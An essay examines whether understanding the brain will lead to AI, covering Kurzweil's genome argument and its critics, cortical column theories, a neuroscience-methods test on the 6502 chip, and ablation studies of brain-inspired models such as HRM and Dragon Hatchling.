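Neuroscientists have worked out how some small circuits compute, but they don't yet know the principles behind human intelligence, and a complete map of a brain might not reveal them. Optimists expect to find those principles partly because they think the brain's design must be fairly simple. Their best-known argument for this simplicity is that a genome can hold only a small amount of information.

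### The genome argument

Kurzweil put a number on the brain's design at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in August 2010. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each one carries two bits:

3 billion × 2 = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil estimates that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes. He says that it is highly repetitive, so it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes without losing any information. He assigns half of that to the brain. At 25 bytes per line, those 25 million bytes would equal a million lines of computer code.

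The compression step is wrong as stated. Programs designed to compress DNA without loss shrink the human genome by only something like a fifth. But there is another way to reach a similar figure. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of the human genome, which suggests that most of the rest could change without much effect:

750 million × 0.082 ≈ 62 million bytes

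So a few tens of millions of bytes is a reasonable estimate, although the brain's share of it is a guess.

### Myers's objection

The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the brain's design is not in the genome. The genome contains instructions for making proteins and for controlling when cells make them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein that helps regulate cell growth and that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence alone and learned it by experimenting on the proteins it interacts with.

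Myers added that nobody could yet use a protein's sequence to predict how it folds. DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since largely solved that problem for single proteins, but knowing a protein's shape still leaves much unknown about what it does in a cell.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed deriving a brain from its genome. He said researchers would study the brain itself, and that the genome's size was one of several reasons to think they would find the brain's design manageable. He also corrected press reports that he had predicted success by 2020, saying he had predicted it for around 2030.

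In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers rejected this weaker claim too. He argued that the information at the start of a process doesn't limit the complexity of the result, because later interactions keep adding more. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, for example, doesn't reveal how much information is in the software it runs.

The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Kurzweil had applied his limit to the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replied that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. He also thought Kurzweil had chosen a favourable example in the Human Genome Project, where the last tenth of the work was no harder than the first, whereas understanding the brain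 may get harder as researchers go deeper. Novella's example of slowing progress was speech recognition, but it improved rapidly once engineers adopted deep neural networks.

### What the argument establishes

Myers is right that the genome doesn't explain the brain, but his point about information is only partly right. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, yet the digits contain hardly any more information than the program, because anyone who has the program can reproduce them. Similarly, interactions between cells that follow from the genome and the laws of chemistry make the brain far more intricate than the genome without adding much to the information needed to specify it. Experience and chance do add information, so Myers's comparison with software fits what a person learns better than it fits the brain's inherited design.

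Kurzweil's argument shows that tens of megabytes are enough to specify a human brain's design, given a fertilised egg, a womb and an ordinary upbringing. But a programmer would have to supply whatever the egg and the womb contribute, which the 25 million bytes don't include. Novella's point about experience is less of an obstacle, since builders could let a machine learn from its surroundings as a child does. They would need the brain's learning rules but wouldn't have to write down everything the machine learns.

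A short description can also be very hard to find or use. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) gives the example of wiring a network by finding the one that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This procedure takes one sentence to state, but following it takes a vast amount of computation, and the resulting network is hard to understand. Kurzweil's argument shows that the brain's design is compact, but not how long people will need to discover it.

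### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the genome's small size to reach a different conclusion. Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the brain's connections would take:

10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times the human genome's 6 × 10^9 bits, so the genome has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that its genome could list every connection.

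Zador infers that evolution has already done much of the learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and a colt walks within hours, too soon to have learned how from experience. Their genomes contain the results of natural selection among a vast number of ancestors, and the genomic bottleneck may favour wiring rules that work in many situations. Zador therefore wants AI researchers to look for better initial wiring as well as better learning algorithms. If he is right, the brain's design is compact because an immense search compressed it, so its compactness gives little reason to expect people to find it quickly.

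Zador's laboratory tested how far such compression can go. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, represented the genome. It calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large network from their labels. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on digits, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's output.

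The rebuilt network recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. On the harder task of recognising objects in small colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

These "genomes" gave the networks a head start, but the networks did not learn any faster. Starting from the digit genome slowed learning slightly when the new task was to recognise clothing. The compression of about 300-fold is far short of the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need by Zador's figures. And the researchers found the compact rules only by repeatedly training the large network, so the experiment doesn't offer a quicker way to find a design that nobody has yet built.

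### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

The design would be easier to find if the brain used the same circuit many times. In 1957, Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, reported recordings from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When his electrode went straight down through the layers, the neurons along its path usually responded to the same kind of stimulation in about the same part of the body. He called each vertical group a column. In 1978, he proposed that all of the neocortex performs the same basic operation, and that the visual cortex handles vision mainly because its input comes from the eyes.

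Kurzweil's 300 million pattern recognisers are a version of this idea. One might detect the crossbar of a letter A, another the whole letter, and a third the word "APPLE". The higher recognisers also send predictions down to the lower ones, so after "APPL" the recogniser for E needs less evidence to respond. Kurzweil models them with hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical method for inferring the most likely hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy signal.

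Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposes a much more capable unit. In his Thousand Brains theory, each of roughly 150,000 columns learns models of whole objects. A column combines what it senses with the location of that sensation in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Suppose two fingers touch a cup. One column detects a rim, which could belong to a cup or a bowl, and another detects a handle, which could belong to a cup or a suitcase. The columns exchange signals and settle on the cup, the only object that fits both. Hawkins thinks each column tracks location with something like grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. His company, Numenta, has built software based on the theory.

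The repeating units in the two proposals differ in size by a factor of a thousand. Kurzweil's has about 100 neurons, while Hawkins's columns have more than 100,000 each if the cortex's 16 billion neurons are divided among them. Kurzweil spoke of a billion cortical modules in 2010 but 300 million in 2012. At 100 neurons each, 300 million modules would contain 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the usual count for the cortex.

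Rewiring experiments provide some of the best evidence for a common circuit. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. The auditory cortex then developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the rewired cortex to see. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring, though each has some features of its own.

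Other evidence points to differences between areas. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute used gene activity to sort cells from two areas of mouse cortex into 133 types, 117 of them types of neuron. They found nearly all inhibitory neuron types in both areas, but most excitatory types in only one. The purpose of columns is also uncertain. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eyes and others barely have any, but this difference has no known effect on their sight.

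Hawkins's theory has some indirect support. In 2021, Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported cells resembling grid cells in the touch area of the rat's cortex. But those cells tracked the rat's position in a room, whereas the theory requires columns to track the position of a finger or whisker on an object.

The cortex seems to have a common layout with many local variations, so what researchers learn in one area should partly apply elsewhere. They would still have to work out how the units connect. Novella objects that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He concedes that Kurzweil may have a point about the primary visual cortex, whose neurons form an orderly map of the visual field, but nobody knows of an equally simple arrangement for abstract thought.

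### Koch's criticism of Kurzweil's model

Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute, reviewed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* for *Science* in 2013. In passages reprinted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he objects that the brain has hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell and isn't built from identical blocks. He agrees with Kurzweil that data about the brain are growing exponentially, but thinks understanding is growing much more slowly. Vice quotes him accusing Kurzweil of citing only a few convenient studies and of confusing the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, with the cortex. Kurzweil had called his model the only possible one that met all the constraints. Koch called the claim that it would soon explain the human brain "complete bosh", given that nobody could yet explain the worm's 302 neurons.

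The anatomical mistakes are embarrassing, but they don't rule out a repeated circuit. Neither does the number of cell types, since one circuit could contain many. The worm is a much better objection, because its tiny nervous system had been mapped since 1986 and researchers still could not explain how it worked.

Kurzweil also relies on the fact that his statistical method worked in speech-recognition software. A letter about the same book in The New York Review of Books points out that brains and computers may both recognise patterns but in different ways. Speech engineers have since largely replaced hidden Markov models with neural networks, so even the engineering evidence for the method is weaker than it was.

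### A microprocessor as a test case

Methods for explaining the brain are hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied them to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Hobbyists had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The hobbyists' simulation tracks every transistor and wire accurately enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviours".

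Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would produce a description like this.

| Method | What it returned | Why it didn't explain the chip |
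|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that hold data and those that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type, and the groups don't show how it processes an instruction |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors were essential for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one | Transistors do small general jobs, and none is specific to a game |
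| Tuning curves, which relate activity to a stimulus | A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in neurons | Very simple interactions produced the same statistics |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
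| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It also found a false link and missed a real one |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Finding those signals doesn't reveal what the chip computes |

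The results from disabling transistors are the easiest to misread. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. A transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* might belong to an adder and perform an operation that the other two games didn't need while starting up, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier essay, imagines a similar study of a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. The investigator learns that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but not how the card produces one.

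Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their test was limited. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the start-up. They say that running a program that repeated one operation would have made the results more informative, and that better theories would have helped, because anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

### Would better methods work?

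Some neuroscientists think comparing the brain with a chip is unfair. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that the two are "not really comparable", because an entire field has spent decades developing theories and tools for the brain. Neurons also differ from transistors in many ways, and damage to a brain often changes its behaviour slightly, whereas damage to a chip stops it from working. But the chip should have been easier to understand, since it has fewer parts, no randomness and a complete record of its activity.

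In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster suggests a method that Jonas and Kording didn't try. Researchers could control the inputs to one transistor and observe its output, then do the same with a logic gate, then an adder. With the wiring diagram, they might work up to an engineer's description of the chip. This could well succeed, because engineers build chips from separate modules, but Benster concedes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules too.

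Disabling several parts at once can also correct some of the mistakes. Suppose either of two units can do a job worth 10 points. Removing one doesn't lower the score because the other takes over, so testing them one at a time makes both look useless. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount a unit adds over every order in which the units could be added. Each unit here adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 5.

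Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, calculated Shapley values for the parts of a small network that played *Space Invaders*. Removing one neuron with all its connections hardly changed the score, but removing only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than removing any other single connection. The Shapley values identified this neuron as the most important in the network. The number of combinations of parts to test doubles with each added part, so the researchers had to use random samples even for this network. Ranking parts by importance also doesn't explain what they do, so the researchers had to examine the network's inhibitory connections to see what the neuron did.

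Better theory may matter more than better statistics. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures perform which computations. Lewicki agrees that data aren't enough. He compares neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when people could describe the planets' motion but not explain it.

The fly's compass, a ring of neurons that tracks its heading, shows that this approach can work. In 1995, William Skaggs and colleagues proposed that such a ring could track which way a rat's head is pointing. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw the predicted pattern of activity in the fly's brain. Researchers had a specific idea to look for, and the circuit was unusually easy to recognise. They have no comparably precise theory of how people reason or plan.

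### Copying without understanding

A supporter of brain emulation can answer that none of this matters, because people can copy a machine without understanding it. In the chip study, for example, the methods in the table failed to explain the 6502, but the simulation built from its wiring still ran the games.

That worked because the hobbyists knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neurons vary far more than transistors, and the simulations of mapped brains show what can go wrong when modellers have to guess the neurons' properties. If a brain model produces the wrong behaviour, finding the faulty guess takes some knowledge of what the circuit should be doing. Still, complete enough measurements could in principle replace a theory of intelligence.

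Engineers could run a copy of a brain faster without understanding it, just as they can speed up a chip's clock without knowing what the chip computes. Changing what the copy can do is harder. For example, the 6502 microprocessor adds 8-bit numbers in one step. To make it add 16-bit numbers in one step, an engineer would have to find its adder and registers and know how they work together.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) count a circuit as reverse-engineered when someone can change its behaviour in a desired way with as few alterations as possible, working from a short summary instead of a complete simulation. They prove that no single procedure can do this for every possible system. The proof doesn't rule out success with a particular brain, and they solve several toy examples.

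Builders could also try to improve a brain emulation by trial and error. Evolution produced human brains without understanding them, and engineers train artificial networks whose workings they can't fully explain. But most random changes to a working brain would probably do harm, and testing each one could require the emulation to learn for years of simulated time, so builders would need to know at least which changes were worth trying.

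Builders might need only a fairly modest understanding of the brain's circuits. Zador says there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle missing from a mouse's, and that much of human intelligence seems to come from a more elaborate neocortex. If so, builders might make a copied brain more capable by adding cortex, without knowing exactly how each circuit computes. They would still need to know how to connect the new cortex to the old and how it should learn.

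According to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil told the 2009 Singularity Summit that nobody was claiming emulation alone would produce AI, and that engineering the brain would let people understand intelligence. The magazine's reporter objected that Kurzweil and his followers hadn't explained how engineering the brain would lead to that understanding. An emulation would be an excellent experimental subject, because researchers could record every neuron, disable any part and restart from the same state. But Jonas and Kording already had that kind of access to a far simpler system, and it didn't lead them to an explanation of how the system worked.

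## Have ideas from neuroscience made AI more capable?

Ideas from neuroscience have made AI more capable, but most of the clear cases are decades old. The inventors of artificial neural networks borrowed a useful idea from the brain without knowing how the whole brain works. Neuroscience has contributed much less to recent progress. In the brain-inspired system that outsiders have tested most closely, the hierarchy modelled on the cortex added little.

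### What early AI borrowed

Artificial neurons come directly from neuroscience. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that networks of highly simplified neurons could compute logical functions. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, trace deep learning back to that work. Today's networks still add up weighted inputs, but most no longer imitate spikes, the all-or-nothing pulses that biological neurons send. They learn by backpropagation, which did not come from studying the brain, although Hassabis and colleagues credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first recognizing its implications for AI.

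Convolutional networks, which led the revival of neural networks in the 2010s, draw on neuroscience in a more specific way. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in a cat's visual cortex. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cells, and Yann LeCun trained a similar network by backpropagation in 1989.

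A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image to detect the same feature everywhere, then pools nearby responses so that a small shift in the feature's position hardly affects the result. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights per colour channel, however large the image, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176 per channel. With fewer weights to set, the network can learn from fewer examples.

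The idea for convolutional networks can't have come entirely from the cortex, because neurons in different places have no way to share one set of weights. The design was already more than twenty years old when a convolutional network won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By then, researchers had fast GPUs and over a million labelled photographs.

It is less clear that AI owes experience replay to neuroscience. DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels and the score, stored its past experiences and kept training on random samples of them. Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, say that theories of memory directly inspired this method. According to those theories, the hippocampus replays recent events during rest, and the neocortex gradually learns from the replays. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had introduced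 experience replay in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Neuroscience may therefore have encouraged DeepMind to use a technique that AI researchers already had.

### Reinforcement learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning has exchanged ideas with brain research in both directions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning around 1980 while trying to explain how animals learn. If a bell predicts food and a light predicts the bell, an animal comes to value the light too, even though food never directly follows it. A learner can manage this by comparing each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the reward:

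error = reward + γ × (new prediction) − (old prediction)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and is set to 1 here. Suppose a monkey receives one unit of juice shortly after a light. At first it predicts no juice, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once it has learned that juice follows the light, the unexpected light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not arrive, the error is −1.

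Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons first fired in response to unexpected juice, later fired in response to the light instead, and paused when expected juice didn't come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with the algorithm that Sutton and Barto had already developed by drawing on research on animal behaviour.

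Two decades later, AI research again came before the matching discovery in neuroscience. In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved reinforcement learning by having algorithms predict a range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do something similar, with some encoding higher predictions than others. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) that AI is now setting new directions for neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues think such discoveries also help AI, because finding an algorithm in the brain is a reason to put more work into it. Neuroscience contributes less this way than it would by supplying the algorithm.

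### Transformers and scaling

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, owes little to recent neuroscience. Its main mechanism, called attention, scores how relevant other words are to each word and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, say that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks. The resemblance is slight. People attend to a few things because they can't process everything, while a transformer scores all the available words in parallel. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this kind of attention in 2014 to solve a practical problem, which was that translation networks squeezed each sentence, however long, into one fixed-length list of numbers.

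Neuroscience has contributed even less to scaling. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data and computing, which let them predict how well larger models would do. Their work did not depend on any finding about brains.

Google researchers showed the same year that transformers could replace convolutional networks in vision. The structure that engineers had taken from the visual cortex and built into convolutional networks was most useful when data were scarce. Those networks did better with about a million training images, but a transformer with much less built-in visual structure did better with 300 million.

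### The case for borrowing more

Hassabis and colleagues argue that studying the human brain should narrow the search for generally intelligent AI, because the range of possible designs is vast, probably very few of them would be generally intelligent, and the brain is the only proof that any such design exists. They want to borrow the brain's algorithms and ways of representing information, and leave the details of its cells to projects such as Blue Brain.

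James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, made a similar argument in 2018 in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, published by the MIT School of Science. His main evidence is machine vision, where decades of engineering had fallen far short of human performance until researchers trained brain-like networks. He thinks vision is only one layer of intelligence and that other layers would yield similar breakthroughs. But he also says the vision networks succeeded once hardware was good enough to train them on millions of images. He listed using language and writing poetry among the things no AI could do, but language models now do both, mainly because of transformers and scaling.

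Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun, Bengio and Hawkins, propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, in a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Developers could start with worms and flies and work up to primates, and tests could also cover learning, memory and social behaviour. Zador and colleagues chose movement and perception because these evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent. They infer that the step from animal to human intelligence is much smaller than the step to matching an animal.

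Since 2022, AI has advanced especially quickly in the abstract skills that were expected to be a small last step. This is evidence that we don't have to build the artificial beaver first, though the test could still be valuable for robotics. In a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador describes the history of AI as borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting", and turning them into algorithms. He thinks there is still much to borrow, since even simple animals find food and stay alive for years without supervision, and social animals cooperate.

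### The bitter lesson

Sutton drew a different conclusion from the same history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and methods that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computers got cheaper. Sutton called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and thought researchers should build systems that discover such things for themselves.

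One reply is that the brain is a source of general methods as well as specific knowledge. For example, temporal-difference learning, which Sutton himself helped derive from animal learning, works for both backgammon and robots. Convolution is also fairly general, and Sutton accepted that modern vision networks kept it.

I find no conflict between that reply and the essay's main point, but the reply leaves a practical problem.

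Nobody knows in advance which features of the brain are general methods and which are accidents of biology, such as slow neurons. The best way to find out is to compare a network's results with and without a given feature.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a set of puzzle benchmarks, did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a system that attracted millions of views online in 2025. In the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system scored 40.3% with only 27 million parameters, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high at 34.5%.

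Wang and colleagues based the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on the idea that higher areas of the cortex work slowly and abstractly while lower areas handle details quickly. A fast module updates several times, then a slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. An outer loop feeds the result back in for refinement up to 16 times, and the network receives a correction after every round of training.

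ARC Prize reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation called the first score impressive for such a small model, then changed parts of the system and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
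| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubled |
| Train on the 400 test puzzles' examples only, without 560 other puzzles | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little, and the small gap may be partly due to HRM using more computing. Most of the gain came from the outer loop. Wang and colleagues also justify the loop biologically, citing the brain's many feedback connections. But ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design. People have also long solved equations by repeatedly improving a rough answer. The loop's success therefore doesn't show that copying the brain helped.

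Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed the hierarchy and biological arguments of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The resulting Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network to update both its working notes and its current answer. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won first place in the paper awards described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The model solved 87.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles, against 55% for HRM. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered its Sudoku score to 82.4%.

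The learning rule made a bigger difference. HRM calculates its corrections from only the last step of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues consider it more biologically plausible than tracing errors back through every step. Jolicoeur-Martineau's new model instead traces errors back through a whole cycle of reasoning. Switching it to HRM's method lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 56.5%, so the more brain-like method performed much worse here.

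These small models are also less general than their scores suggest. Each puzzle has an identification label, and the network learns during training which transformation goes with which label. It trains on the example grids of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that replacing the label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. On Sudoku, HRM scored 55% when trained on 1,000 puzzles. Its nearly perfect score came from training on a larger dataset of 3.8 million, although its abstract gives the impression that 1,000 were enough.

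*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) emphasises that a small network can still need a lot of computing. The Sudoku version of the Tiny Recursive Model runs its network 21 times per round for 16 rounds, or 336 times for one answer. On ARC-AGI, such models also solve many altered copies of each puzzle and choose the final answer by vote.

Large general models have since scored far higher than HRM on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports 98% for Google's model at $0.52 per task. HRM's verified run cost $1.48 per task, but that included training.

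### Dragon Hatchling and Monty

Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, makes a stronger claim to have brought language models and brains together. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe a language model whose short-term memory consists of connections that change as it reads. They follow a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

new strength = old strength + (activity of neuron A × activity of neuron B)

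If the connection from neuron A to neuron B has a strength of 0.2 and the two neurons' activities are 0.5 and 0.6, the strength rises to 0.5, so A then influences B two and a half times as strongly. Only about 5% of the neurons are active for any one word or word fragment.

Kosowski and colleagues report that Dragon Hatchling performs comparably to GPT-2-style transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. This is a respectable result at a small scale, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it doesn't show a lead over current models. It also doesn't show how much the brain-like memory contributed. In the version they tested, that memory is mathematically a form of linear attention, a simplified relative of the transformer's mechanism that engineers already used. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a successful outside attempt to train a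 small version, which wasn't meant to compete with leading models.

In August 2026, Pathway (2026) announced that a 150-million-parameter successor, BDH-CQ, had scored 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 per task. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at about 11 times the cost. Pathway calculated its own cost from hardware time, while the price of a commercial model may include a profit. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, and Richard Zhong, a researcher at New York University, each reproduced BDH-CQ's score. Pathway lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers.

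BDH-CQ costs roughly 1/740 as much per task as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it solves less than a third as many puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model scored higher than BDH-CQ on the public puzzles, with a twentieth of the parameters and a design that doesn't rely on biological arguments. Pathway attributes BDH-CQ's low cost to reasoning in the network's internal state instead of in text, but HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model also reason this way.

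Monty, from the Thousand Brains Project, departs further from ordinary deep learning. It implements Hawkins's theory of cortical columns, with software modules in place of columns and a small sensor that moves over an object. In 2025, Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on simulated household objects and reported that it learned new objects quickly, with little computation, and without forgetting old ones.

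The brain-inspired part probably matters here, because Monty recognises objects by where their features are. Its resistance to forgetting has a simpler explanation, which is that it stores a separate model of each object, so adding one needn't overwrite another. Recognising objects and their positions is a much narrower task than ARC-AGI, so there is no direct comparison with frontier models.

### What brains still seem to do better

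People learn language from far fewer words than chatbots do. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to narrow this gap by training models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by early adolescence. On the contest's tests, the best entry in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Better network designs helped most. Many teams trained their models on simple material first, to imitate how children learn, but this mostly brought little or no gain. In the second year, the organisers found that models trained with more computation tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was limited.

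Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience is no longer such a clear human advantage. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that manages the model's context OpenAI's way. However, the model had an enormous amount of training before it saw the games.

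Continual learning remains harder. Brains change their synapses throughout life, usually without wiping out old skills. Hassabis and colleagues describe one attempt to copy this, elastic weight consolidation. When mice learn a task, some dendritic spines grow and stay enlarged even while the animals learn other things. The algorithm similarly protects the weights that mattered most for an old task, by adding a penalty when training on a new one:

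penalty = (λ ÷ 2) × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

The number λ sets how strongly the network protects its old skills. If two weights each move by 0.1, and one is a hundred times more important to the old task, the penalty for moving that one is a hundred times as large. Neuroscience suggested this method, which let one network learn several Atari games in sequence but did not solve the problem of forgetting old skills in large language models.

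In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and measured how much it forgot. Its score on general questions it had previously been able to answer fell by 89% when they updated all its weights, by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter, and by 11% when they changed only a few entries in a special memory layer. Brains may also protect memories by changing few synapses at a time, but Lin and colleagues chose which entries to change with a formula from text search rather than neuroscience.

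### Does resembling a brain help?

Researchers compare networks with brains by showing both the same images or sentences. They use the activity of the network's units to predict the responses of recorded neurons, then check the predictions on new material. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. Nobody had trained the networks to match those neurons, so improving their object recognition had made them more brain-like.

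In 2018, Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and colleagues found that this relationship largely disappeared among networks that classified more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In a 2025 study of over 600 vision models, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger models kept behaving more like people, but their similarity to neurons levelled off. Also in 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that language models became more similar to the brain's language areas as they learned grammar, but that this similarity tracked their later gains in knowledge and reasoning much less closely.

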